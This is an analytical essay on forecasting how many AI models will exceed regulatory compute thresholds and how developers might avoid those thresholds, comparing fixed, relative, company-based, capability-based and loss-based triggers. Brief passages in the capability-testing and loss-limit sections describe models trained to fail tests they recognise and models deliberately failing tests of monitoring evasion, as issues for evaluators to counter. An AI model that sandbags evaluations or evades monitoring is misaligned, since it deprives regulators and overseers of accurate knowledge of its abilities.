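The median scenario continues existing trends, with the largest training run growing by a factor of 4.6 each year. In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints investors, who finish the data centres already under construction but build nothing larger. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy. Epoch AI first put the 2030 hardware at $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one, then lowered both figures because training all the predicted models would have taken an implausible amount of electricity. It made no similar adjustment for regulation.

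### Why the two forecasts differ

The two forecasts agree fairly well for the first two years and then separate. The brackets in the table show 90 percent intervals.

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, above 10^25 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | Epoch AI's median scenario, above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | About 10 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | About 30 |
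| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | About 80 |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | Not stated |

Kumar and Manning's forecast reaches 80 models one year later than Epoch AI's. One probable reason is that they assume the share of compute used for training falls from 40 to 30 percent in 2027, so training compute grows only about threefold that year. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used for the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, and the number of notable models also rises by 18 percent.

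In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the compute budget limits how many models are released. Epoch AI instead fixes the number of releases in advance, which caps the count above any threshold, and calculates total compute from the forecast releases. Its median scenario implies that the largest run uses about 20 percent of the compute used by all notable models, close to the middle of Kumar and Manning's range for that share.

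Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so they are not independent. The database includes only publicly known models that are notable in some way, for example because they have more than 1,000 citations, have over a million monthly users or cost over $1 million to train. Nearly every model close to the frontier qualifies, but many smaller ones don't. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. As the frontier moves beyond 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the forecasts will miss more of the models above those thresholds.

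Kumar and Manning's results also depend heavily on some inputs. If they give equal weight to the two growth rates, the median for 2028 rises from 81 to 101 models above 10^26. If smaller models get a much larger share of compute than in the past, the median rises from 81 to 113 models above 10^26 and from 165 to 359 above 10^25. Epoch AI found that its counts could change by up to a factor of two depending on which past year's distribution of model sizes it used.

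### How well the methods predicted the past

Kumar and Manning applied their method to the years 2020 to 2023, and its 90 percent intervals contained every observed count. For example, the median prediction for the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 was four, which matched the actual count. They had fitted the method to data that included those years, so these results are weaker evidence than a test on new data would be. In four of the twelve checks at fixed thresholds, both the predicted and actual counts were zero.

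They also predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, compared with 24 in Epoch AI's count. But they had set the largest 2024 run to match the estimated size of GPT-4o, so an important input to the prediction came from 2024 itself.

In a harder test, Epoch AI used only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would appear in 2024, and was off by an average of five models across four thresholds. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3, the average error was 8.5 models. The test covered only part of the method, because Epoch AI extended the trend in training compute directly instead of deriving it from investment and hardware.

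Neither test could show whether the methods work when a threshold law applies. The duties in Europe and California began after the years tested, and the largest known models of those years were below the 10^26 threshold of Executive Order 14110.

### Whether the forecasts allowed for the law

Both forecasts assume that developers will behave much as they did before the laws. Epoch AI writes, "we do not account for regulation itself impacting the number of AI models". Kumar and Manning warn that the EU and American rules might make it "less attractive for companies to release in-scope models", in which case their forecast could be too high.

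Kumar and Manning also explain why a model above a threshold may not be covered. For example, a Chinese developer might release a model only in China, or a video generator might not count as a general-purpose model in Europe. The forecast leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, though they may take on duties of their own. Epoch AI likewise counts DeepSeek-R1 and the V3 model it was built from as one model, because they share an original training run.

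The economist Robert Lucas described the general problem with such forecasts in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists were using statistical relationships from past data to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas argued that these relationships partly reflect how people behave under the existing policy, so they may break down when the policy changes. For example, higher inflation had often come with lower unemployment. If a government tries to use this relationship by keeping inflation high, workers and firms learn to expect it, and the gain in employment disappears.

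The Lucas critique applies to some inputs of the two forecasts much more than to others.

| Input | Used by | Likely effect of a threshold law |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of AI chips | Kumar and Manning | Very small |
| Hardware performance per dollar, length of the largest run | Epoch AI | Very small |
| Investment in the largest run | Epoch AI | Small while that run is far above the threshold |
| Share of compute spent on training released models | Kumar and Manning | Could fall if developers move compute to use, or to models they keep internal |
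| Distribution of model sizes | Both | Fewer models just above the threshold, more just below |
| Number of releases | Epoch AI directly, Kumar and Manning indirectly | Could fall above the threshold and rise below it |

Chip supply depends on factories, power stations and the total demand for AI, most of which a threshold law does not affect. Epoch AI estimated that the hardware for the largest training run cost about $3 billion at the start of 2025. A compliance cost of $5 million is less than 0.2 percent of that, too little to change how many chips a leading developer buys. But it can change how a developer plans a run that would end just above a threshold. The critique is therefore most relevant to the distribution of model sizes, mainly in the narrow range near a threshold.

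The share of compute spent on training is harder to judge, because forecasters disagree about its current value. Kumar and Manning note that another Epoch AI model puts it at 90 percent for 2024, perhaps because that figure includes experiments. According to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. Epoch AI also thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. The true share may therefore be below 40 percent, but assuming 40 percent gives about the right count for 2024, whereas assuming 90 percent gives 46 models instead of 24. For later years, changes in the share matter more than its exact level.

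### How large the error from avoidance would be

Let N(x) be the number of models above x FLOP in a forecast that ignores the law. Suppose that developers consider stopping at the threshold T only if their preferred run is smaller than r times T, and that a fraction a of them do so. The number of models above the threshold is then

N(T) − a × [N(T) − N(rT)]

The effect of avoidance on the number of covered models depends on how many models are close enough to the threshold for their developers to respond. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP, including 2 above 10^27, which leaves 22 in between. If these 22 are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, 30 percent of them, or about 7, are below 2 × 10^26. If developers cut half of those training runs to stay under the threshold, the count falls from 24 to about 21. The forecast's interval is 12 to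 38, so nobody could detect a change of this size from the count.

Subtracting medians like this gives only an approximate count. The forecast's 2025 models are probably closer to the threshold than an even spread implies, because the largest 2025 run in the median case is only about 3 × 10^26. That would put about 9 models below 2 × 10^26 instead of 7. But California's law did not apply until January 2026, so the developers of the 2025 models had much less reason to stay below the threshold. Only four or five of the models just above the threshold date from 2026. If half of those moved below it, the count would fall to 22.

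The assumption that developers would respond up to 2 × 10^26 is also on the high side. In the earlier notch calculation, a developer facing a compliance cost of $5 million would cut back only if its preferred run was below 1.4 × 10^26, and one facing a cost of $10 million would do so only if its preferred run was below 1.6 × 10^26.

Many developers would also face less than the full cost, because they would already have another covered model. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They came from only twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

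The count would fall below Kumar and Manning's interval only if 13 of the 24 models moved under the threshold. Even if the smallest moved first, these would include every model up to about 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer of the largest of these would have to cut its training compute by three quarters, which would set it back about a year and a half if algorithmic progress is equivalent to doubling compute every nine months. Almost no developer would do that to save a few million dollars.

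The result is similar for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The median forecast for the end of 2026 has 53 models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but 23 of them date from 2024 or earlier. If the remaining 30 are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, about 11 lie below 2.4 × 10^25, the limit if compliance costs $5 million. If developers cut back half of those 11 to stay below the threshold, the count above 10^25 falls from 77 to 71, with an interval of 51 to 119.

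The forecast could easily be off by as much in the other direction. Public estimates usually leave out later training. If that training adds 50 percent to each total, about five of the models from 2025 and 2026 that the forecast puts below 10^26 would be above it, which is more than the three that avoidance removed.

### A general move to smaller training runs

Distillation and heavier use of inference could have a much larger effect, because they can reduce training compute for models of every size. If all developers divide their training compute by s, a model stays above the threshold T only if it would otherwise have used more than sT, so the number of covered models becomes N(sT). The table assumes the same even spread as the first calculation.

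| Change | Models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 24 |
| Half the models between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 move below the threshold | 21 |
| All the models between 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 move below the threshold | 17 |
| Every run uses half as much compute | 17 |
| Every run uses a quarter as much compute | 11 |
| Every run uses a tenth as much compute | 2 |

Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let developers match earlier performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute, so a tenfold reduction is plausible. But developers have usually used such gains to train better models instead of doing smaller runs, so the real effect should be much less than tenfold.

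When Kumar and Manning raised the share of compute spent on training to 90 percent in 2025 and 70 percent in 2026, which makes every run larger, their median forecast of covered models at the end of 2026 rose from 24 to 34. Lowering the share would make runs smaller and reduce the median.

Two rows of the table give a count of 17. In one, every developer near the threshold has avoided the law. In the other, every developer has halved the size of its runs, possibly for reasons unrelated to the law. Only avoidance would cause bunching at 10^26, so the distribution of sizes could distinguish the two cases, though the count can't.

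### Counts under a relative threshold

Kumar and Manning also predicted how many models a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run to date, would cover. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028 if the threshold covers every model within one order of magnitude of the largest run. The median is 6 to 8 a year for half an order of magnitude and 20 to 24 for one and a half.

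These counts are steady largely because of the method. The number of models per order of magnitude depends on the largest run's share of compute, and Kumar and Manning use the same range of shares for every year from 2025. At 15 models per order of magnitude, ranges of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude would contain 7.5, 15 and 22.5 models, which match all three of their results. The medians would change only if compute became more or less concentrated in the largest runs.

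The number of models within one order of magnitude of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Kumar and Manning's intervals for 2025 to 2028 run from 6 to 35 models, which allows for this variation.

Epoch AI uses the same quantity as an input. Its median scenario has about 7 such models in 2025 and 11 in 2030, while its other two scenarios have 3 and 56 in 2030. A regulator using a relative threshold could therefore expect roughly 10 to 15 models a year, though the number could be several times higher.

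Avoidance would slightly lower these counts too. If half of the developers within a factor of two of a relative threshold cut their compute to stay below it, the threshold would cover about 13 models a year instead of 15. This reduction of about 15 percent would stay the same over time, because the threshold keeps moving into the range where developers are training. At a fixed threshold, the percentage reduction shrinks as the frontier moves away. By the end of 2028, the same response at 10^26 would remove about 8 of 81 models, or 10 percent.

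### The forecasts and the actual counts

Epoch AI's list had 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP around mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, which implies about 34 for mid-2025. That is close to Epoch's count, but the comparison tests only a few months of the forecast, because the count had already reached about 30 when they published in April.

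The number is also uncertain. The list includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training, and three video generators that might not be general-purpose models under EU law. Epoch AI couldn't rule out another 22 models, so the true count could have been as high as 55. That uncertainty is several times larger than the effect of avoidance on the European count.

The list had only Grok-3 and, on a speculative estimate, Claude Opus 4 above 10^26. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, brings the total to three. Kumar and Manning expected between 3 and 11 by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected about 10. Other models may have crossed the threshold without enough public information to estimate their training compute.

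Public data for 2026 are sparser, but they suggest that the largest training runs have grown more slowly than either forecast assumed. Epoch AI's summary of its findings, which links to data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's medians imply a largest run of about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2026. If the true figure were 5 × 10^26, their method would predict about 10 new models above 10^26 that year instead of 17. Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP also suggests slower growth than forecast. But the largest actual run may be much larger than the largest known one, since the leading developers now publish so little.

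### Why a shortfall would not show avoidance

Slower growth in computing power could leave the number of covered models further below forecasts than avoidance would. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

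The newer rate is close to the 2.25 that Dean assumed for the stock of computing power, but well below the 4.1 that Kumar and Manning used for AI workloads. If the stock also grows 2.5 times a year, AI workloads can grow 4.1 times a year only if the share of the stock used for AI rises by a factor of 1.6 each year. Over four years the share would rise about sevenfold, which is possible only if it started below about 14 percent.

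If compute for AI workloads instead grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2024, training runs would be 39 percent smaller than forecast in 2025 and 63 percent smaller in 2026. Assuming each year's models are spread evenly, the number of models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 would fall from 24 to about 16. That is a drop of about eight without any developer reacting to a law, compared with three in the avoidance calculation.

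Training runs may also stop getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because better hardware and methods become available during the run. It expected frontier developers to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90 percent interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. If runs stopped getting longer, growth of fivefold a year would fall to about threefold, unless developers used more chips to compensate.

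Developers may also have lost confidence in larger training runs. By late 2024, headlines reported that scaling up pre-training no longer brought sufficient returns, and Transformer says that the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 strengthened those doubts.

In an earlier forecast, Epoch AI calculated that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. No model is known to have done so until Grok-3 in February 2025, one month after President Trump revoked the order that set a threshold at 10^26. The forecast was a few months early for reasons other than developers waiting for the order to end, though the dates alone might suggest that they were. Epoch AI uses Grok-3 as an example of a run that lasted about 100 days, so xAI must have started it by November 2024, while the order was still in force.

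Even if the number of covered models matched the forecast, some developers could still have avoided the threshold. Faster growth in chip supply, or later training that the forecast left out, could have pushed enough other models over the threshold to make up for those kept below it.

### Including the response in a forecast

A forecaster could keep most of the existing methods and add a final step for the developer's choice of whether to stay below the threshold. The program would draw each model's size as it does now and treat it as the size the developer would prefer without a law. It would then assign the model to a developer with a certain revenue, a set of markets and perhaps another covered model, since these details determine the compliance cost.

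The program would next apply the notch calculation to every model just above a threshold. Since the compliance cost is uncertain, each repetition could draw a different value, for example between $1 million and $10 million. Some developers would keep their original plans even where stopping short was slightly cheaper, so the forecast would also need the fraction of developers who respond, which is a in the formula. French employment data offer a rough starting point for this fraction, but shortening a training run is a different decision from hiring one fewer worker.

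Only part of any change in training is a response to the law, so forecasts need a separate input for general changes such as distillation. Forecasters could estimate how much would change without the law by looking at developers with little at stake, such as those below the US revenue threshold, or at models far from any threshold. They could then produce one distribution with the law and one without, and the difference would be the law's predicted effect.

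Better data on models above the European threshold should become available. Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, according to the text of the article reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The list would replace outsiders' guesses about which models are covered, but it would omit models just below the threshold, where any avoidance would show up.

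The early notifications might be more useful, because they include some training runs that haven't finished. If a provider tells the Commission that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP and then stops training at 9 × 10^24, the Commission can ask why. But a provider that planned from the start to stay below the threshold would never appear in these records.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, describes the EU's supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. Developers may have had little fear of enforcement until then, and large runs take months to plan, so a forecast should assume that any response to the EU rules builds up gradually from late 2026.

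A change in the threshold would be the clearest test of whether developers are avoiding it. Kumar and Manning point out that the EU can move its threshold in either direction. If the Commission raised it from 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and developers had been avoiding the old threshold, the cluster of models just below 10^25 should disappear and a new one should form below 3 × 10^25. There is no reason to expect changes in chip supply or algorithms to produce that pattern.

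## Rules that leave less room for avoidance

Moving the European threshold would help show whether developers have been avoiding it, but lawmakers may prefer a rule that is harder to avoid. They could lower the compute threshold or tie it to the size of the largest training run. They could also put the duties on companies instead of models, or test what each model can do. Each option blocks some ways of avoiding the rule but gives developers something new to adjust.

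### A lower fixed threshold

The most prominent proposal is the 10^25 threshold in a discussion draft of a federal bill, which Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, check developers' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

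According to Hashim, the draft would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Developers would then face a single American threshold of 10^25, down from 10^26.

This change would mainly stop developers from avoiding the rules by cutting their training compute slightly. A developer that now stops at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut its training compute by 90 percent, which few frontier developers could accept. The change would do less about distillation and heavy inference, since a student model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would still fall below the threshold.

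The American threshold would also be the same as the European one, so a developer could avoid both sets of duties by reducing a run's compute once. If each set cost $5 million and none of the work overlapped, the combined $10 million would give developers a reason to shrink runs of up to 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP to below the threshold, compared with 2.4 × 10^25 for the European duties alone. The same tests can satisfy both regulators, so the actual limit is between these two figures.

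Better algorithms would gradually weaken the lower threshold too. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take less than 10^25 in a little over two years at the slowest rate, or in about seven months at the fastest. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is discussing a ban on training above a threshold rather than disclosure duties, but the same arithmetic applies. If models that can be trained below the threshold become dangerous, governments have to lower it again.

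David Sacks objects that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. In a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduces, he accepts that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warns that the draft would eventually reach most of Silicon Valley. Training prices support his warning. On Heim and Koessler's optimistic assumption, adjusted for cheaper chips, a 10^25 FLOP run cost only about $3 million by late 2026, which many start-ups can afford.

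However, Anthropic has proposed applying this threshold only to large developers, so a start-up could train such a model and have few obligations until it grew. The 33 models above 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI listed in 2025 came from twelve developers. There must be more such developers by now, but they probably don't include most Silicon Valley companies. The bill's reach would depend at least as much on how it defines a large developer as on the compute threshold.

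Anthropic's Anthony Cimino did not answer Sacks directly. His public reply, which Mowshowitz reproduces, addressed four other complaints, about overriding state laws, blocking models, the level of harm required and updating the rules. Cimino said that the required level of harm came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider it.

Transformer favours raising the threshold slowly, so that only a handful of the largest developers have to comply. The aim is to catch new dangers where they are likely to appear first, in the models trained with the most compute. Barnett is more concerned with dangers that become cheaper to reproduce every year, and these call for a falling threshold, so a single number can't serve both purposes well.

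### A threshold that follows the largest run

A relative threshold rises automatically as training runs get larger. For example, a law could cover every model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used for the largest run to date. None of the seven measures works this way. The main advantage is that the regulator's workload would stay steady. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that such a threshold would cover 14 to 16 new models a year.

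The regulator would have to know the size of the largest training run, and even experts disagree about how today's models compare with a fixed threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* put the 10^26 threshold several orders of magnitude above current models, which meant that none met it. An analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought a few models had already met it. Epoch AI's figure of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3 supports the outside analysts' view.

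The largest publicly known training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10^25. If Anthropic's next model takes 1.5 × 10^27, as Vladimir Nesov guesses, the threshold would rise to 1.5 × 10^26. Every Claude model trained with less than 10^26 would then fall below it, including any previously covered. Anthropic would not train a model that large just to exempt its older ones, because the run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But a company that planned the run anyway would benefit from the higher threshold, and so would its competitors.

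The older models would be just as dangerous as before. A law could keep a model covered once it has crossed the threshold, but new models would still be a problem. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, so does the compute a developer can use without being covered. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the best uncovered model gains the equivalent of fifteen times as much compute each year, compared with three times under a fixed threshold. A relative threshold therefore limits the number of covered models by letting uncovered models improve faster.

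A threshold that changes over time has one advantage against developers who make small cuts in training compute to stay below it. A developer planning a run months ahead can't be sure where the threshold will be when training ends, so it has to leave a margin. The value lost grows roughly with the square of the cut, so a developer that doubles its cut to be safe loses about four times as much. But the same uncertainty affects developers who only want to know whether they need a compliance programme. If a regulator published the threshold once a year to help them, developers trying to avoid the rules would also know what number to stay below.

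### Duties that attach to the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposes regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of each model that crosses a threshold. Regulators would identify these companies by a measure such as their spending on AI research and development.

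A threshold based on a company's spending removes the benefit of avoidance methods that work on one model at a time. A company above the threshold can train a smaller model, distil it or give it more inference compute, and its duties stay the same. Such a threshold also suits duties that concern the whole company, such as protecting model weights and managing internal use. By contrast, the Carnegie Endowment notes that most of SB 53's requirements apply only to developers that pass both the compute and the revenue threshold.

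Michigan's House Bill 4668 comes close to a company rule. According to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, it has no compute threshold and applies to organisations that spent at least $100 million over the past year, provided that at least $5 million went into one model. Because the second condition applies to individual models, a large company could escape the bill by keeping each model below about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is what $5 million buys at late-2026 prices on Heim and Koessler's assumption. It would also have reason to record failed experiments and data preparation as general research instead of as costs of a model.

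A company threshold also creates a notch, but a narrower one. Suppose the law covered companies that spend at least $1 billion a year on AI research, and compliance cost $5 million. Under the assumptions used earlier for training runs, only companies that would otherwise spend between $1 billion and about $1.1 billion would cut back to avoid the law. That range extends about 10 percent above the threshold, compared with 40 percent for a run at 10^26, because the compliance cost is small relative to the whole budget. OpenAI, whose spending on research compute was projected at $9 billion for 2025, would be far above the range.

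A large company could instead change its legal structure by funding a separate laboratory that trains the models and licenses them back for a modest fee. SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliates, which covers ordinary subsidiaries but perhaps not a formally independent laboratory with one main customer. A revenue test also misses a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet. A spending test would cover that laboratory, but it would need rules on who counts as the spender when a partner supplies the chips.

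Small, capable firms are the larger gap. A company that distils a strong model or builds on open weights may spend only a few million dollars and stay far below any company threshold. Lawmakers usually exempt such firms on purpose. The California Assembly added a $100 million revenue test to SB 53 to avoid overburdening small start-ups, and according to a later analysis, the figure was raised to $500 million in response to opponents. A higher figure protects more start-ups but also exempts more companies that could train a dangerous model.

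A law could also count compute across the whole company. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit how much compute AI companies use to make their models more capable. They would cap this total, but a law could also use it to decide which companies to cover. If a developer trained a teacher model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a student model with another 9 × 10^25, the total would include both, which no American state law does. It could also include experiments, which use much of a developer's compute.

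Companies would then have a reason to relabel a training experiment as safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield therefore want a definition that holds up despite relabeling, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI progress. They say the simplest safe definition counts everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one that leaves companies free to use their remaining compute to improve safety, but suggest dropping some of the exemptions if they prove too hard to judge. Counting everything seems the better choice for deciding coverage, where the consequence is paperwork and testing instead of a halt.

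### Deciding by what a model can do

Testing is the most direct way to identify the dangerous abilities that concern lawmakers. A model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whether it gained that ability from pre-training, a teacher model or reinforcement learning. The EU's AI Act already lets the Commission designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

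The Commission can also consider a model's reach. Under Annex XIII of the Act, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the European market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A developer could try to stay below that number by selling through a reseller that counts as one customer, but the Commission weighs several criteria together and could disregard the arrangement.

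A developer that wants to avoid designation based on capability has to make its model perform badly on the relevant tests. It might remove the ability, for example by leaving material on dangerous viruses out of the training data. This is what the regulator wants, if the ability is really gone. But the developer could also train the model to refuse or fail when it recognises a test, or submit results from short answers when customers can pay for long reasoning. Evaluators can make this harder by writing new questions, giving the model much more inference compute, and fine-tuning it on the task to see whether a hidden ability comes back. They need access to the model to do this, and fine-tuning may require its weights.

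Transformer's main argument for keeping compute thresholds is that, without a filter, regulators would have to require expensive evaluations of every new model, which only the largest companies could afford. If a full set of tests cost $200,000, testing the 77 models that Kumar and Manning expected above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026 would cost about $15 million. Testing the more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face would cost more than $16 billion, nearly all of it spent on models with no new dangerous abilities.

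Timing is also a problem. Transformer notes that many of the other proposed triggers, such as the number of users or the harm a model has caused, can only be measured after release. Capability tests can be run earlier, but only if someone knows that the model exists and has a reason to test it.

Some versions of SB 1047 tried to combine the two measures by also covering models with capabilities similar to those of models trained above the compute threshold. Such a clause could cover a distilled model or one trained with better algorithms. If the law fixed the comparison to the models of a particular year, the clause would work like a compute threshold that falls as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Developers would argue about which tests establish similarity. Transformer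 calls the clause "a bit of a fudge" but says a fast-moving industry may need one.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed another replacement for compute. On November 22, according to 机器之心, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and of an unreleased model. He proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. As Kaplan describes the proposal, each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

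This would be a voluntary limit on progress rather than a test of which models a law covers, but developers would have similar reasons to stay within it. Loss has one clear advantage over compute: it reflects better training methods, which can lower a model's loss without changing the amount of compute used. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who considers loss a better guide than compute for this reason, since greater efficiency seems to account for much of the recent acceleration.

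Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with three objections, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can change the measured loss by altering the training setup or the evaluation format. A limit on loss would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make a model more capable.

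The published figures support the first objection. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 respectively on Anthropic's capability index. An agreement not to go below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 (loss 0.876, score 137) but allowed the higher-scoring o3 (loss 0.902, score 149). Mowshowitz also notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have left developers free to make nearly all the progress of that period.

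The figure can shift, for example, with the way a developer cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict text equally well, but one's tokens average four characters and the other's average five. The second model's loss per token is 25 percent higher because it predicts more text at each step, so it would appear to be further from the limit. Measuring loss per character removes this difference, but the result still depends on the choice of test text. Mowshowitz makes the same point about comparing developers. He adds that Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits it used little test text.

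Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another problem that Anthropic raised. Developers waiting at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train and be ready to move faster once the limit was lifted. Developers that stay just below a compute threshold can do the same, but they can use what they find without waiting for permission.

Kaplan's objection applies less to a threshold on total compute, because the European and American rules count the compute used for reinforcement learning. But these thresholds don't reflect improvements in algorithms, whereas a threshold based on loss would. Law has been slow to adjust to such changes in how AI is developed. In January 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing rules on the assumption that larger pre-training runs were the path to more capable AI,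 just as companies were turning to other methods.

Kaplan's objections are strongest against using loss as the only limit, and Pachocki had proposed using other measurements too. Kaplan favours measuring a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer than loss to the risks that both companies describe, but they are harder to define, and measuring the ability to evade monitoring depends on tests that a capable model might deliberately fail.

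### Powers to update the rules

Any fixed measure goes out of date, so it matters who can change it. In the EU, the Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold without a new law. It has not done so, despite the pressure Bertuzzi described.

California's arrangement is weaker. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly, legislators removed that power and instead told the state's Department of Technology to make recommendations on scope. These are due every year, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The first are due around the start of 2027, and only the legislature can act on them.

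The Anthropic draft is more rigid in some respects. Hashim points out that it would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. With the state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Better algorithms could make a threshold of 10^25 outdated within two years, but it might stay in force much longer if Congress wrote it into the statute and gave no agency the power to change it.

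A credible power to lower the threshold discourages avoidance even before anyone uses it. A developer that shrinks a training run to 0.99 × 10^26 permanently gives up some of the model's value. If it expects the threshold to drop to 3 × 10^25 within a year and to cover models already on the market, it can expect at most a year of exemption in return. A power to raise the threshold can have the opposite effect, because a developer slightly above it may delay building a compliance programme in the hope of becoming exempt.

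California may change the duties before it changes the threshold. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on November 18 for mandatory safety standards, independent testing at every stage of development, and emergency shutdown powers. The state could also cap AI systems that design their own successors. The baseline standards would apply to "all AI companies", so, taken literally, developers could not avoid them by staying below 10^26.

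If legislators instead added the new duties to the existing definition of a covered model, avoidance would become more attractive. For example, if mandatory testing raised the compliance cost from $5 million to $20 million, developers would have reason to cut back runs of up to about 1.8 × 10^26 operations at 2024 prices, instead of 1.4 × 10^26. The way a law defines who is covered therefore matters more as the law becomes stricter.

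### Compute as one trigger among several

Three hypothetical developers show how differently the rules work. The first is an AI company with $2 billion in revenue and an equally large research budget, and its leading model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The second is a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a distilled model, trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, that is very good at breaking into computers. The third is a retailer with $20 billion in revenue, a small AI budget and a mediocre general-purpose model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

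| Rule | AI company | Start-up | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | No | No | Yes |
| Over 10^25 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Yes | No | Yes |
| Over a tenth of the largest known run | Yes | No | Yes |
| Over $1 billion a year in AI research spending | Yes | No | No |
| Dangerous abilities found in tests | Yes, if it has them | Yes, if someone tests it | No |

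The current US rule covers only the retailer, whose model probably matters least. Only a rule based on testing can cover the start-up, but the regulator needs some other way to learn about the model before it can be tested.

Transformer, like Heim and Koessler, defends compute for that limited purpose. It argues that alternatives such as spending or number of users are even less closely related to a model's performance. This is a good reason to keep compute in the law, but not to make it the only trigger for an evaluation. Incident reports, complaints from researchers or a sudden jump in public test scores could also trigger one, and each would cover some models that a compute threshold misses.

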